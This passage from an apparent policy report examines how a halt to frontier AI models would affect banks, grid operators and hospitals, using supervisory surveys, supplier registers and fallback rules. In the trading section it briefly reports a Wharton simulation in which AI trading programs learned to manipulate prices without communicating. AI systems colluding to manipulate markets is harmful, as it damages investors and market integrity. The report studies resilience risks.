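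The overlap between highly material systems and frontier models matters more for a halt. In 2024 foundation models made up 17% of AI uses, and firms rated 12% of those as highly material. Highly material uses of foundation models were therefore 2% of all AI uses, and about 13% of the highly material ones. The remaining 87% or so of highly material uses relied on other kinds of AI, which would have kept running if frontier models had been shut down.

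The 2026 accounts do not split generative systems by materiality, so we can conclude only that highly material generative systems make up at most 7% of the total. Counting only third-party systems would not justify a lower limit, because the Bank's 2024 definition of third-party use covers only cases where an outside company carries out most of the development or deployment. A bank that writes its own software around a rented frontier model could therefore report the system as internal, even though it would lose that system on the first day of a service shutdown.

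### The ECB's figures and the Cambridge survey

The ECB collects data on AI every year from the large banks it supervises, and over 85% of them use AI. Because the banks are answering their own supervisor, keen users are less likely to be over-represented than in an open survey. The British figure is almost the same, at 86%, but its sample also includes insurers, investment firms and small lenders. When adoption is this high, the rate gives supervisors little further information.

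A 2026 University of Cambridge survey covers far more countries, with 628 respondents across 151 jurisdictions, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. That is an average of about four per jurisdiction, too few to describe any one country. The survey is more useful for its warning about "collective forgetting", in which people lose the ability to step in by hand because AI has done the work for so long. This would weaken a manual fallback without changing any of the indicators in the British survey.

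### The EU register of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for digital services. Supervisors collect the registers every year. A rented AI model counts as a digital service, so a bank that contracts directly for one should list it.

Each firm must record which of its functions each service supports, and whether those functions are critical or important. Under DORA, a function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially damage the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. For services that support such functions, the firm must also record how easily it could do without the supplier.

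| What the firm records | Possible answers | What it would show about a service shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the service | From not significant to full | Whether the function is likely to suffer at all |
| Substitutability of the supplier | From easy to replace to not replaceable | Little, because rival suppliers' frontier models would be off too |
| Return of the service in-house | Easy, difficult or highly complex | Whether the firm could run something itself, though not how soon |
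| Exit plan | Yes or no | That a plan exists, whether or not anyone has tried it |
| Effect of ending the service | Low, medium, high or not assessed | The firm's own estimate of the damage |

The register records these entries together for each contract and function, so a supervisor can search for services that combine full reliance, no exit plan and a high impact if the service ends. The British survey's published totals do not allow such a search.

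AI is hard to find in DORA's registers because the standard list of service types has no category for it, though it does have categories for software licensing, data analysis and several kinds of cloud service. A supervisor who wants to find frontier models has to search for the names of their developers.

That will work for a bank that rents a model directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose instead that a bank buys payment-checking software from a small vendor, which rents an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud. The bank's contract is with the vendor, and Amazon and Anthropic are nth-party dependencies, meaning suppliers of the supplier. DORA requires firms to list subcontractors and their place in the chain, but only those that effectively underpin a service supporting a critical or important function. The bank has to learn of them from the vendor, which may regard the choice of model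 as a trade secret or as a detail that changes every few months. The bank's entry might describe the service as "software as a service" and list Amazon as a subcontractor without mentioning Anthropic.

British regulators are working on the same gap. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium have been considering, with an industry group on operational resilience, how to make the AI supply chain more visible, from hardware and cloud services to data. Until it is more visible, a register is more reliable for confirming that a bank depends on a frontier developer than for ruling this out.

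### Which suppliers count as critical

Registers also help EU authorities decide which suppliers to oversee directly. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would hurt the financial system, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as telecoms, data and IT-services firms. The authorities must update the list every year.

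In Britain the Treasury, after consulting the regulators, can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. According to Wraight, the Treasury has designated four suppliers: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Irish operating company and Oracle's British one. Oversight was due to begin on 13 July 2026.

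Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British list, and neither was on the first European one. Google, which develops the Gemini models, is a partial exception because its cloud arm is on both lists, though the authorities designated that arm for its importance as a cloud provider. The large cloud companies also rent out other developers' models, so much of the sector's use of frontier AI runs through designated companies.

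Oversight of critical third parties offers limited protection in a service shutdown. It concerns the resilience of the services they provide, such as whether they can keep their data centres running through a power failure or a cyberattack. A cloud company could meet every such requirement and still have to stop offering a model because the developer had withdrawn it or a government had banned it. The bank's requests would then return errors even though the servers were running normally.

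A shutdown can also come from outside government. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, points out that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. It adds that the Bank of England expects resilience from other important technology suppliers as well as designated ones. Under British rules, firms remain responsible for planning for a supplier's failure, whether or not the Treasury has designated that supplier.

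In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on whether regulators were doing enough about AI, and the regulators' replies were published in April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability rejected the committee's charge of a "wait and see" approach. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks from frontier AI as a more prominent threat to financial stability, and warned that common technologies and suppliers were tying financial firms more closely together. Firms seem to share the concern about suppliers. In the 2026 survey, 40% rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and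 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

### Which kind of AI does the work

The 2022 survey is still the best guide to which tasks matter, because it asked firms which of their machine-learning applications were critical to a business area. Firms rated 14% of their applications as critical. The share was 34% in credit, 31% in payments and highest, at 40%, in treasury, the department that manages a firm's own cash and funding. Treasury had so few applications that the 40% probably represents two systems.

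The Bank published those results a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost all of the applications must have been predictive AI. Banks had come to rely on AI in credit and payments before frontier models were available. Older methods were still the most common in 2024, when gradient-boosted trees, the technique used in the hospital's sepsis score, made up 32% of uses, and transformers, the design behind large language models, made up 10%.

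**Fraud detection** mostly uses predictive models. When a customer pays by card, a model compares the amount, place and device with past spending and returns a score in a fraction of a second. A large language model would be slower, more expensive and probably no better. A third of respondents used AI against fraud in 2024, and another 31% expected to within three years. In a service shutdown, scoring would continue, but investigators might lose an assistant that summarises cases and have to go back to reading the files.

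**Money-laundering checks** use predictive and generative AI at different stages. Fixed rules and predictive models search transactions for suspicious patterns and produce alerts. Staff investigate each alert, and generative AI can help them gather evidence and draft a report. Without generative AI, alerts would arrive at the same rate but staff would clear them more slowly, so a backlog would build up over days or weeks. It is also hard to tell which stage a purchased product covers, and third parties supplied 64% of AI uses in risk and compliance in 2024, close to the highest share of any business area.

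**Credit scoring** is another predictive task. A lender typically uses a model to estimate the chance of default from income, debts and repayment history. Lenders often have to explain a refusal, which favours models with few, known inputs. Frontier models are more useful for reading supporting documents, such as a small company's accounts, so a shutdown of frontier AI would delay loans that need a lot of paperwork and barely affect simple ones. Lenders other than banks would be hurt most if the score itself failed, since they rated 42% of their machine-learning applications as critical in 2022 and bought 34% from third parties. However, a halt on frontier AI would not cause that failure, which would have to come from the score's own supplier.

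In **trading**, automated programs have placed orders for decades, and many use predictive models. Firms are more cautious about newer AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report. The same article illustrates a risk of using AI with a simulation from the Wharton business school, in which trading programs came to manipulate prices without ever communicating. If frontier models became unavailable, analysts would lose help with research, but the trading programs would keep running.

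Payments run on conventional software that moves money according to fixed rules. Firms mostly use AI for checks along the way. The companies that operate exchanges, payment systems and similar infrastructure were the slowest adopters in 2024, when 57% of respondents used AI. In 2022, they and other payment firms bought only 4% of their machine-learning applications from third parties and ran 2% on cloud computers, which means few outside companies could have switched these applications off. Both shares may well be higher now.

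No more than 9% of the full-survey respondents in 2026, or about nine firms, expected that within a year they would have agents that start payments, make trades or approve outcomes for customers. The survey counts a small broker and a bank with 20 million customers equally, so the share of payments at risk depends on which firms these are.

**Customer service** is where frontier models are most likely to do the work themselves, because customers ask questions in ordinary language. In 2026, 16% of full-survey respondents used agents to communicate with customers automatically, and 34% expected to within a year. When the model stops working, customers have to phone. This is a nuisance for most of them, but an hour's wait can be expensive for someone whose card has just been stolen, and a customer locked out of an account may be unable to buy food or pay rent. The length of the wait depends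 on how many call-centre staff the bank kept after it introduced the agent.

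## Energy: from forecasting to the control room

No electricity regulator seems to publish a survey like the Bank of England's. To find out where AI matters on a power grid, an analyst has to follow the operating staff's work and ask which tools they use at each step. Some of the best accounts come from three American grid operators. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. PJM Interconnection serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid.

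### How operators keep supply equal to demand

Power lines don't store electricity, so power stations and batteries have to supply what customers are using at every moment. If they supply too little, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal value, which is 60 cycles a second in North America. If it drops far enough, automatic switches cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Operators stay well away from that point by working through five steps:

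1. Forecast demand, wind and sunshine for the coming hours and days.
2. Schedule the power stations that will run tomorrow, since some take many hours to start, and decide which equipment may close for maintenance.
3. Estimate the state of the network, meaning the voltages and power flows everywhere on it, from thousands of meters that are not all accurate.
4. Test what would happen if any one line or power station failed.
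5. Dispatch the power stations by telling each one how much to generate, typically every five minutes. Automatic controls make smaller corrections every few seconds in between.

Most of this is physics and conventional optimisation, which grid operators were doing by computer decades before ChatGPT. In step 3, for instance, a program looks for the set of voltages *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

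Σ (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))² / *σᵢ*²

Here *zᵢ* is the reading on meter *i*, *hᵢ*(*x*) is what the meter should show if the voltages were *x*, and *σᵢ* is the meter's typical error, so a less accurate meter gets less weight. The failure tests start from the estimated voltages. At CAISO they run every five minutes, according to CAISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*, and if a fire knocks out equipment, the program flags any new weak points.

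Forecasting is the clearest example of what could happen if an operator lost an AI system. Suppose an operator expects demand of 50,000 megawatts (MW) at 6 pm tomorrow and schedules enough power stations to meet it, plus 3,000 MW in reserve. If demand is 2% higher than forecast, the extra 1,000 MW comes out of the reserve, leaving 2,000 MW. With a cruder forecast that is 5% too low, only 500 MW would remain, which is less than the output of one large power station. An operator who knows the forecast is poor can schedule more reserve the day before, which costs money but prevents blackouts, so a bad forecast is more dangerous when nobody notices it.

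### Predictive AI at each step

Forecasting is also where operators use AI most. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools that ERCOT built itself. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers, such as bitcoin miners, that can cut their use at short notice. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead. Many of their models are related to the decision trees in the hospital's sepsis score, with a neural network added for some extreme weather. Staff use the results to analyse problems in the market, so both tools are advisory.

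The main demand forecast affects the grid more directly, because its numbers go into the scheduling and dispatch programs. Operators can override it, but they can't reconsider every figure, so in practice software makes decisions using the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, lists load forecasting among the real operational uses of AI, along with inspecting power lines by drone and tracking the growth of nearby trees by satellite.

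Dziho also built a small demonstration model that predicts hourly demand in Texas from past demand, without weather data. Its average error was 480 MW, on a grid whose demand peaks at 70,000 to 85,000 MW. An operator could probably build a usable emergency forecast with similarly little effort, though it might work only for the next few hours because the model relies on recent demand.

The later steps contain much less AI. ERCOT lists detecting faulty meters and calculating safe power flows faster as possible uses. It is also developing a tool to find errors in the data fed into its dispatch program, because its current fixed rules could miss some errors for more than six months. ISO New England is working with Harvard University on generative AI to judge whether the grid would stay stable after a fault (Zheng, *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*). EPRI, the US power industry's research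 institute, ran a contest using data from the Irish grid to see whether AI could speed up the scheduling of power stations (EPRI, 2026).

Even successful trials may never reach the control room. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes several that PJM abandoned. Staff volunteers built a model that forecast some of the power flows between PJM and its neighbours very well, but PJM dropped it because nobody was free to maintain it. Another model used maintenance requests to identify when new equipment was about to be switched on. Each company's requests needed different preparation, so PJM left that job to people.

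After a 2022 storm left PJM with 16 transmission outages to handle at once, it also tested a way of choosing which customers to cut off in an emergency. The tests went well, but operators would still have to check each plan before sending it out. An inventory that counted all these trials as AI uses would exaggerate how much the grid depends on AI.

### Generative AI since 2025

The most advanced use of generative AI in these accounts is at CAISO, California's grid operator. Companies have to ask CAISO before they take a power station or line out of service, and its staff check each request for mistakes and effects on the rest of the grid. In 2025 CAISO began testing Genie, a set of AI agents from the software company OATI. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* describes one agent that picks out important terms in the free-text notes and another that finds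 similar past outages. Others write nightly summaries for staff to review.

Khuhro, an executive at OATI, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie was in daily use by 2026. CAISO also oversees reliability for much of the western US grid, and receives about 700 new requests a day in that role. Each night Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, while human review takes about 40 analyst-hours a day. Genie makes only a first pass and the reviewers still decide, so its eight minutes are not equivalent to their 40 hours. Khuhro gives no figure for the hours CAISO has saved.

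The 40 hours are more useful as a measure of the manual fallback, which hardly any operator publishes. They equal about one working day for five people. If CAISO lost Genie but still had those analysts, their work would be slower and more tedious. If it had only half of them and each request took as long as it does now, about 350 requests a day would go unreviewed, and CAISO would have to postpone the maintenance. Problems would build up gradually, but faster in spring and autumn, when requests peak.

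A shutdown of frontier models might not stop Genie. Latitude Media reports that its language models run inside OATI's data centres, where an outside developer could not cut off access. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's account of the pilot by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, compares the technology to the model behind ChatGPT. Neither account names the models, so it is unclear whether the terms of a halt would require OATI to switch them off.

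PJM uses generative AI further from the control room, to review applications to connect new power stations, which can run to 6,000 pages. In April 2025, it announced that it would work on this with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company (PJM, 2025). Tapestry's tool, HyperQ, checks in minutes whether an application meets the requirements, a task that normally takes weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*. PJM is now using HyperQ in the first round of a reformed application process and will evaluate the tool's impact as the round goes on (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026).

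HyperQ may well call one of Google's frontier models, in which case a shutdown of that service would stop HyperQ. This would not cause immediate blackouts, but a long delay in connecting power stations could leave PJM short of electricity some years later. PJM expects demand to grow by up to 70,000 MW by 2038 and is already worried that new supply is arriving too slowly.

Other software can speed up the engineering studies that new power stations need before they connect to the grid. Utility Dive reports that a program from Pearl Street took 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken the Midwest's grid operator two years, with largely similar results. The example comes from David Rosner, a federal energy commissioner who was urging grid operators to adopt such tools. Rosner called the program automation software, and it is not clear how much of the time saved is due to AI.

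Assistants for the control room are at an earlier stage. EPRI has built one that lets operators ask about alarms in plain English, and its online demonstration covers a single substation. The 2026 version also suggests basic actions. A utility can run it on a laptop with an open-weight model and no internet connection, or connect it to a frontier model through a private cloud. Two utilities could therefore report using the same product in a survey, even though only the one using the cloud would lose it in a service shutdown. EPRI's assistant for engineering studies offers a similar choice, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the options.

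### Frontier models and the control loop

None of these accounts describes a frontier model that controls grid equipment.

| Step | AI already in use | AI in trials or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Demand forecasts, which feed the schedule; ERCOT's battery and large-customer forecasts, which advise staff | Large pre-trained forecasting models at CAISO |
| Schedule | CAISO's outage agents, which advise staff | Faster scheduling of power stations |
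| Estimate the network's state | None described | Detection of faulty meters |
| Test for failures | None described | Faster calculations; stability checks with generative AI |
| Dispatch | None described | Checks on the data going into ERCOT's dispatch program |

The AI that comes closest to acting alone is much smaller. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies from a total of seven countries, covers AI in the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. Some modern controllers contain small pre-trained models that help balance loads or keep a machine in a safe state. The agencies say predictive models are typical of the layers that run equipment, while large language models mostly stay in the business layers. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety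 decisions" about such equipment.

Security rules have a similar effect. ERCOT says it can make only limited use of cloud services because of cybersecurity standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the grid in the United States and most of Canada. The standards, written to keep attackers out, therefore also protect control rooms from the withdrawal of a cloud-hosted frontier model. This protection may weaken, because Khuhro reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has pointed to ways of building cloud-based control-room software that complies with the standards.

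An advisory system can still strongly influence decisions. ERCOT has suggested that language models could one day recommend when to cut off customers in an emergency. An operator with a minute to decide might follow the recommendation without checking it, and after a few years might struggle to decide without the system's advice.

### Fallbacks that grid rules already require

Grid operators have been preparing for computer failures for much longer than they have been using language models. In 2003 the alarm system at an Ohio utility failed without its operators realising, and the blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC's standards, which are compulsory, now address several parts of the problem:

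- Operators on shift have a duty to act to keep the grid reliable, and they may order customers cut off if necessary.
- They must hold a NERC certificate, and their employers must train them for emergencies.
- A backup for the control centre must be able to take over within two hours. The company has to test it every year, for at least two hours.
- If the alarm system fails, a separate process must tell the operators. Someone must also assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, whatever tools are working.

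These rules would help if an AI forecast were suddenly lost. Operators would notice, fall back on an older forecast or their own judgement, and call up extra power stations. They would already have a schedule for the next few hours, and the reserve would cover moderate errors.

The backup centre would be less useful. It protects against a fire or flood at the main site, and the standard requires that neither site depend on the other, but both could get their forecasts from the same outside supplier. If that supplier stopped providing forecasts, moving to the backup wouldn't restore them. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables a system and its backup together. The annual test might not reveal the problem, because a company can pass it with the AI running at both sites. Similarly, a certificate shows that an operator knows how the grid works, but not that they could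 get through a busy shift without an AI assistant.

The rules on failed alarms also would not cover a forecast that arrives on time but is wrong. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4%. Walter and colleagues use this to show how a model can become less accurate when people's habits change, and note that it is hard to tell when to switch to a backup. In the earlier example, a forecast that missed a change of that size would be off by about 5,000 MW. The 2020 drop left grids with too much power available, but an equally large rise would have used up the whole 3,000 MW reserve.

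In their guidance, CISA and its partner agencies recommend that operators list every AI component in their equipment and everything that relies on it. Each AI-enabled process should have a way back to older automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how bad the AI's output has to get before they switch. The agencies also warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

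Some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work, so the agencies advise buyers to ask suppliers whether a product can run on the buyer's premises and who can turn off its AI features. A utility that followed all the agencies' advice would know most of what it needed to know about a service shutdown. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies don't ask operators to send them the lists.

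### What regulators did in 2026

In 2026 NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, were more concerned with AI as a consumer of electricity. On 4 May NERC issued an alert of its most serious kind about large computing facilities, with seven actions that companies must take. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) explains that some large customers had cut their demand within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. In June, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to CAISO's *Large Loads Straw Proposal* (2026).

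These measures matter for a halt, although they do not show where operators use AI. If a government ordered frontier models off and several large data centres powered down at once, demand could drop in the way that worries NERC. This might harm the grid even if its operators used no AI. Spreading the shutdown over several hours should avoid the problem, provided that whoever gives the order consults the grid operators.

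In May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It covers how companies should manage AI but doesn't produce a count of what they use. In the EU, the main legal source is still the AI Act's register, which relies on a narrow definition of a safety component.

### Gas, oil and nuclear power

Gas and oil companies usually have more time than grid operators to respond if an AI system fails. Gas pipelines hold some spare supply and oil companies keep stocks in tanks, so they can often manage for hours or days, while a grid has seconds. Gas and oil companies use predictive models to look for leaks and judge when pumps and compressors need repair. CISA and its partners describe a hypothetical model of this kind that is meant to detect failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Losing it for an afternoon would hardly matter, but a year without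 it would mean more breakdowns or more routine inspections.

Nuclear power stations have long relied on automatic protection systems that shut down the reactor when measurements such as temperature or pressure pass fixed limits. These systems don't need a language model. Nuclear plants have started using generative AI to handle their extensive paperwork. Diablo Canyon in California searches technical documents with a tool from Atomic Canyon that runs on the plant's own computers. If the tool stopped, engineers would take longer to find documents, but the reactors would run as before.

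### How good the map is

The large American operators' own papers and talks are good enough evidence to say that the central steps in the systems they describe, from estimating the state of the network to dispatch, did not depend on frontier models. PJM's account is more believable because it includes projects that failed. But ERCOT's paper dates from August 2025 and PJM's from 2024, and both are old for a subject in which CAISO went from a pilot to daily use in about a year.

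Much less is known about the thousands of local utilities that deliver electricity to homes, or about the AI inside products they buy. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* sorts grid software into four groups: products with no AI, those with AI in development, those that connect to outside AI, and those with AI built in. Products that connect to outside AI are the obvious place to look for frontier models, but the classification doesn't show which utilities use the products or for what. The laboratory's *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) helps utilities judge whether they are ready for AI, but it doesn't count their uses of AI either.

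Dziho's presentation rates AI overall as a "moderate" risk to the Texas grid. This single rating covers growing demand from data centres, faulty algorithms and cyberattacks, so it can't show how critical any particular use of AI is. No grid authority appears to publish a count of AI uses by criticality, even using categories as rough as British banks' materiality ratings.

NERC would be well placed to produce one. Companies had until 3 August to respond to its alert on computing facilities, and NERC could use another alert to ask about AI in their control rooms. For each use, it would need to know which of the five steps the AI supports, whether the AI calls an outside model, and how many hours the operators have worked without the AI in the past year.

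## Healthcare: risk scores, imaging devices and note-writing

Unlike the power industry, US healthcare has a regular national count of AI. The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body, surveys hospitals about their computer systems every year. The federal health IT office (ONC, or ASTP in some of its 2025 reports) funds the survey and publishes results from it. The results are good evidence of which kinds of AI hospitals have, but they don't show what staff do when a tool stops working. That depends on the task, the hospital's procedures for computer failures and what the hospital has done with any time the AI saved.

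### The American hospital survey

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. The survey goes to the chief executive of every US hospital. In 2024, 2,253 non-federal acute-care hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%, and ONC weighted their answers to adjust for lower response rates among some kinds of hospital. The 71% figure is based on the 2,080 hospitals that gave a usable answer, which excludes those that answered "don't know".

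The question was whether the hospital used "machine learning or other predictive models" that show their results in or through its electronic record system. That wording also covers older statistical formulas such as APACHE IV, which estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying. In the 2024 answers, 52% of hospitals had machine learning in the record system and another 16% had only the older kind of model (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). Nearly a quarter of the hospitals counted in the headline figure may therefore have had nothing in their record system that most people would call AI.

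Large hospitals and members of hospital groups are well ahead, as are customers of Epic, the biggest vendor of record systems.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Predictive AI in the record system | Generative AI in the record system |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 27% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 34% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 42% |
| Independent | 37% | 16% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 39% |
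| Epic customers | 90% | 49% |
| Customers of other vendors | 50% | 3% to 16%, depending on the vendor |

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) has the newest results. It covers 2,203 hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025, with a response rate of 55%. About 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. Hospitals that reported any use reported an average of nine of the 16 uses listed on the form.

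Two comparisons with 2024 can mislead. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but that rate, 32%, covered only generative AI inside the record system. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, a little less than double. Predictive AI inside the record system seems to have fallen from 71% to 57%, but hospitals probably didn't remove their models. The 2025 analysis counts "don't know" answers as not using AI. The new form also asked separately about AI inside and outside the record system, so some hospitals may have reported the same model as inside it in 2024 and outside it in 2025.

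Epic's customers make up just over half of these hospitals, and in 2025 they were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than similar hospitals with other systems. If Epic lost access to the language model behind one of its features, hundreds of hospitals could lose that feature on the same day.

The American Hospital Association (2026) added AI agents to the form for this year's survey. It also asks whether six specific tools, including a sepsis algorithm and one that flags bleeding on head scans, are in routine use or only being piloted. Those answers should be more informative than "uses predictive AI". But the association doesn't ask which model a tool uses or how staff would manage without the tool. The form also has a single column for tools a hospital built itself and tools from outside companies, although the hospital may be able to keep only its own tools running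 without outside help.

### The FDA's list of devices

The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is the most quoted source on medical AI. It had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed an earlier version with 1,247 entries, the oldest from 1995.

An entry on the list means that a company may sell the device. The list gives the decision date, the submission number, the device and company names, the panel that led the review and a product code. It does not show how many hospitals bought the device, whether they switched it on or how many patients it has assessed. A device in 500 hospitals counts the same as one that was never sold, so the number of entries could rise while use stayed flat.

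Even if the FDA's list recorded use, it would be a poor guide to what a shutdown of frontier models would disrupt. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that no device authorised by September used generative AI or a large language model. This is hard to confirm from the list, because the FDA has said only that it hopes to identify such devices in a future update. Radiology accounts for most entries, as AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports, and the typical radiology device is a narrow image model, so most of the listed AI would keep working during a shutdown. Assistants that draft notes generally fall outside the FDA's definition of a device, so the list omits most of the AI that would stop working.

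### Europe and the NHS

*Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), from the World Health Organization's European office, reports a survey of governments rather than hospitals. Of the 50 countries that answered, 32 (64%) said they already used AI-assisted diagnostics, and half said they had chatbots for patients. Among EU countries the shares were 74% and 63%, according to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, which summarises a follow-up report. A country counts as a user whether it has AI in one hospital or all of them, and all countries count equally regardless of size. The answers date from June 2024 to March 2025, before most of the growth found in the American survey.

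The National Health Service (NHS) in England doesn't seem to publish a count like the AHA's. NHS England issued guidance on note-writing tools in April 2025 and keeps a register of suppliers that certify themselves against its requirements. Hospitals can use the register to see what they can buy, but like the FDA's list, it doesn't show which hospitals use which tools. A hospital that has bought a tool may also not be using it yet. Researchers at University College London followed an NHS programme that paid for AI to help read chest scans. In June 2025, about 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 hospital trusts were still not using it with patients.

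### What each tool does and what replaces it

The percentages below are from the 2025 American survey. The column on frontier models is a judgement based on how such products usually work, because the survey didn't cover this.

| Use | Hospitals | Does a frontier model do the work? | Usual source | What staff do without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for sepsis and other deterioration | 70% | No | Often the record-system vendor | Check vital signs and judge the risk themselves |
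| Help with reading images | 55% | Rarely | Other companies | Read the scans unaided, in the usual order |
| Notes from recorded visits | 73% | Often | Record-system vendors and other companies | Type or dictate |
| Draft messages to patients | 42% | Often | Record-system vendor | Write the replies |
| Billing codes | 45% | Sometimes | Mixed | Read the notes and choose the codes |
| Requests for insurers' approval | 30% | Often | Mixed | Fill in forms, phone or fax |
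| Scheduling | 53% | Rarely so far | Mixed | Use standard slots and phone patients |

If a sepsis score failed, nurses could use a simpler one, such as the NEWS2 early-warning score used in British hospitals, which they can add up by hand from breathing rate, blood pressure and a few other signs. A failure of the whole record system would be more dangerous, because nurses would lose their charts as well as the sepsis score, which takes its inputs from the record.

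Imaging tools are less exposed to that problem because 73% of the hospitals that use them get them only from companies other than their record-system vendor. The survey's category covers all AI that helps interpret images, so fewer than 55% of hospitals may have the kind that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue.

Note-writing is the most common use and the most likely to depend on a frontier model. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of these tools, mentions a health system where more than 7,000 doctors used them in 2.5 million visits over 14 months, or roughly 6,000 a day. The nearest substitute is dictation software. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, explains that this software only turns what a clinician deliberately says into text, so the clinician has to decide what belongs in the note. Dictation software existed long before frontier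 models and can run without one. It can replace the note-writing tool only if the hospital has kept its dictation licence and the software doesn't rely on the same cloud service.

Of the hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients, 77% get it solely from their record-system vendor. The vendor often uses another company's language model. Epic, for example, announced in 2023 that it would draft messages with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. A hospital with that feature has a contract with Epic but also depends on OpenAI and Microsoft, either of which could end the service. Clinicians would then go back to writing their own replies, and patients would wait longer for answers. That delay matters if a patient has described chest pain in a message instead of phoning.

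A third of hospitals use AI to summarise patients' charts when one nurse hands over to another, and a quarter do so when patients arrive from elsewhere. These uses are newer and get less attention than note-writing, but they are closer to patient care. A nurse who takes over eight patients at 7 am may not have time to read the charts herself before the first round of drugs is due.

Losing the AI used in billing would harm the hospital before it harmed patients. The AI suggests the codes that determine what an insurer pays. Without it, human coders would have to work through the notes, and bills would go out late. Hospitals can manage that for a while, but some quickly ran short of cash after the 2024 cyberattack on the claims processor Change Healthcare.

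US insurers often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment, and generative AI can assemble the request from the patient's record. Hospitals probably still have people who can do this by hand. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over 60% of family doctors found these requests a substantial burden in 2024, whether or not they could complete them inside the record system. Hospitals also still use post and fax, with 73% sending patient records that way in 2025 and 80% receiving them. The insurer may be the weak point. If it uses a frontier model to screen requests and has kept few reviewers, patients could wait weeks for treatment however quickly the hospital fills in its forms.

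Most scheduling tools predict which patients will miss an appointment, so the clinic can book someone else. A clinic that lost such a tool would have more empty slots or more crowded waiting rooms. Losing an AI agent that answers the phone and books appointments would be more disruptive. The AHA's 2026 form gives a scheduling agent as its example of the new category.

Clinical decision support, or advice to clinicians about a diagnosis or treatment, is the category that most needs a closer look. It was in use at 54% of hospitals. Either predictive or generative AI can provide this advice, and the survey doesn't separate the two, so we can't tell how many hospitals use a frontier model for advice on treatment.

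Clinicians also use chatbots that the hospital never chose. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are freely available to individuals, unlike the systems that hospitals select and manage. If a nurse uses one to check a drug interaction, that use may not appear in any hospital's inventory. If the chatbot were shut down, she would have to use the hospital's drug reference or ask a pharmacist. Both are slower but more reliable in an emergency if she already knows how to reach them.

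### Downtime procedures

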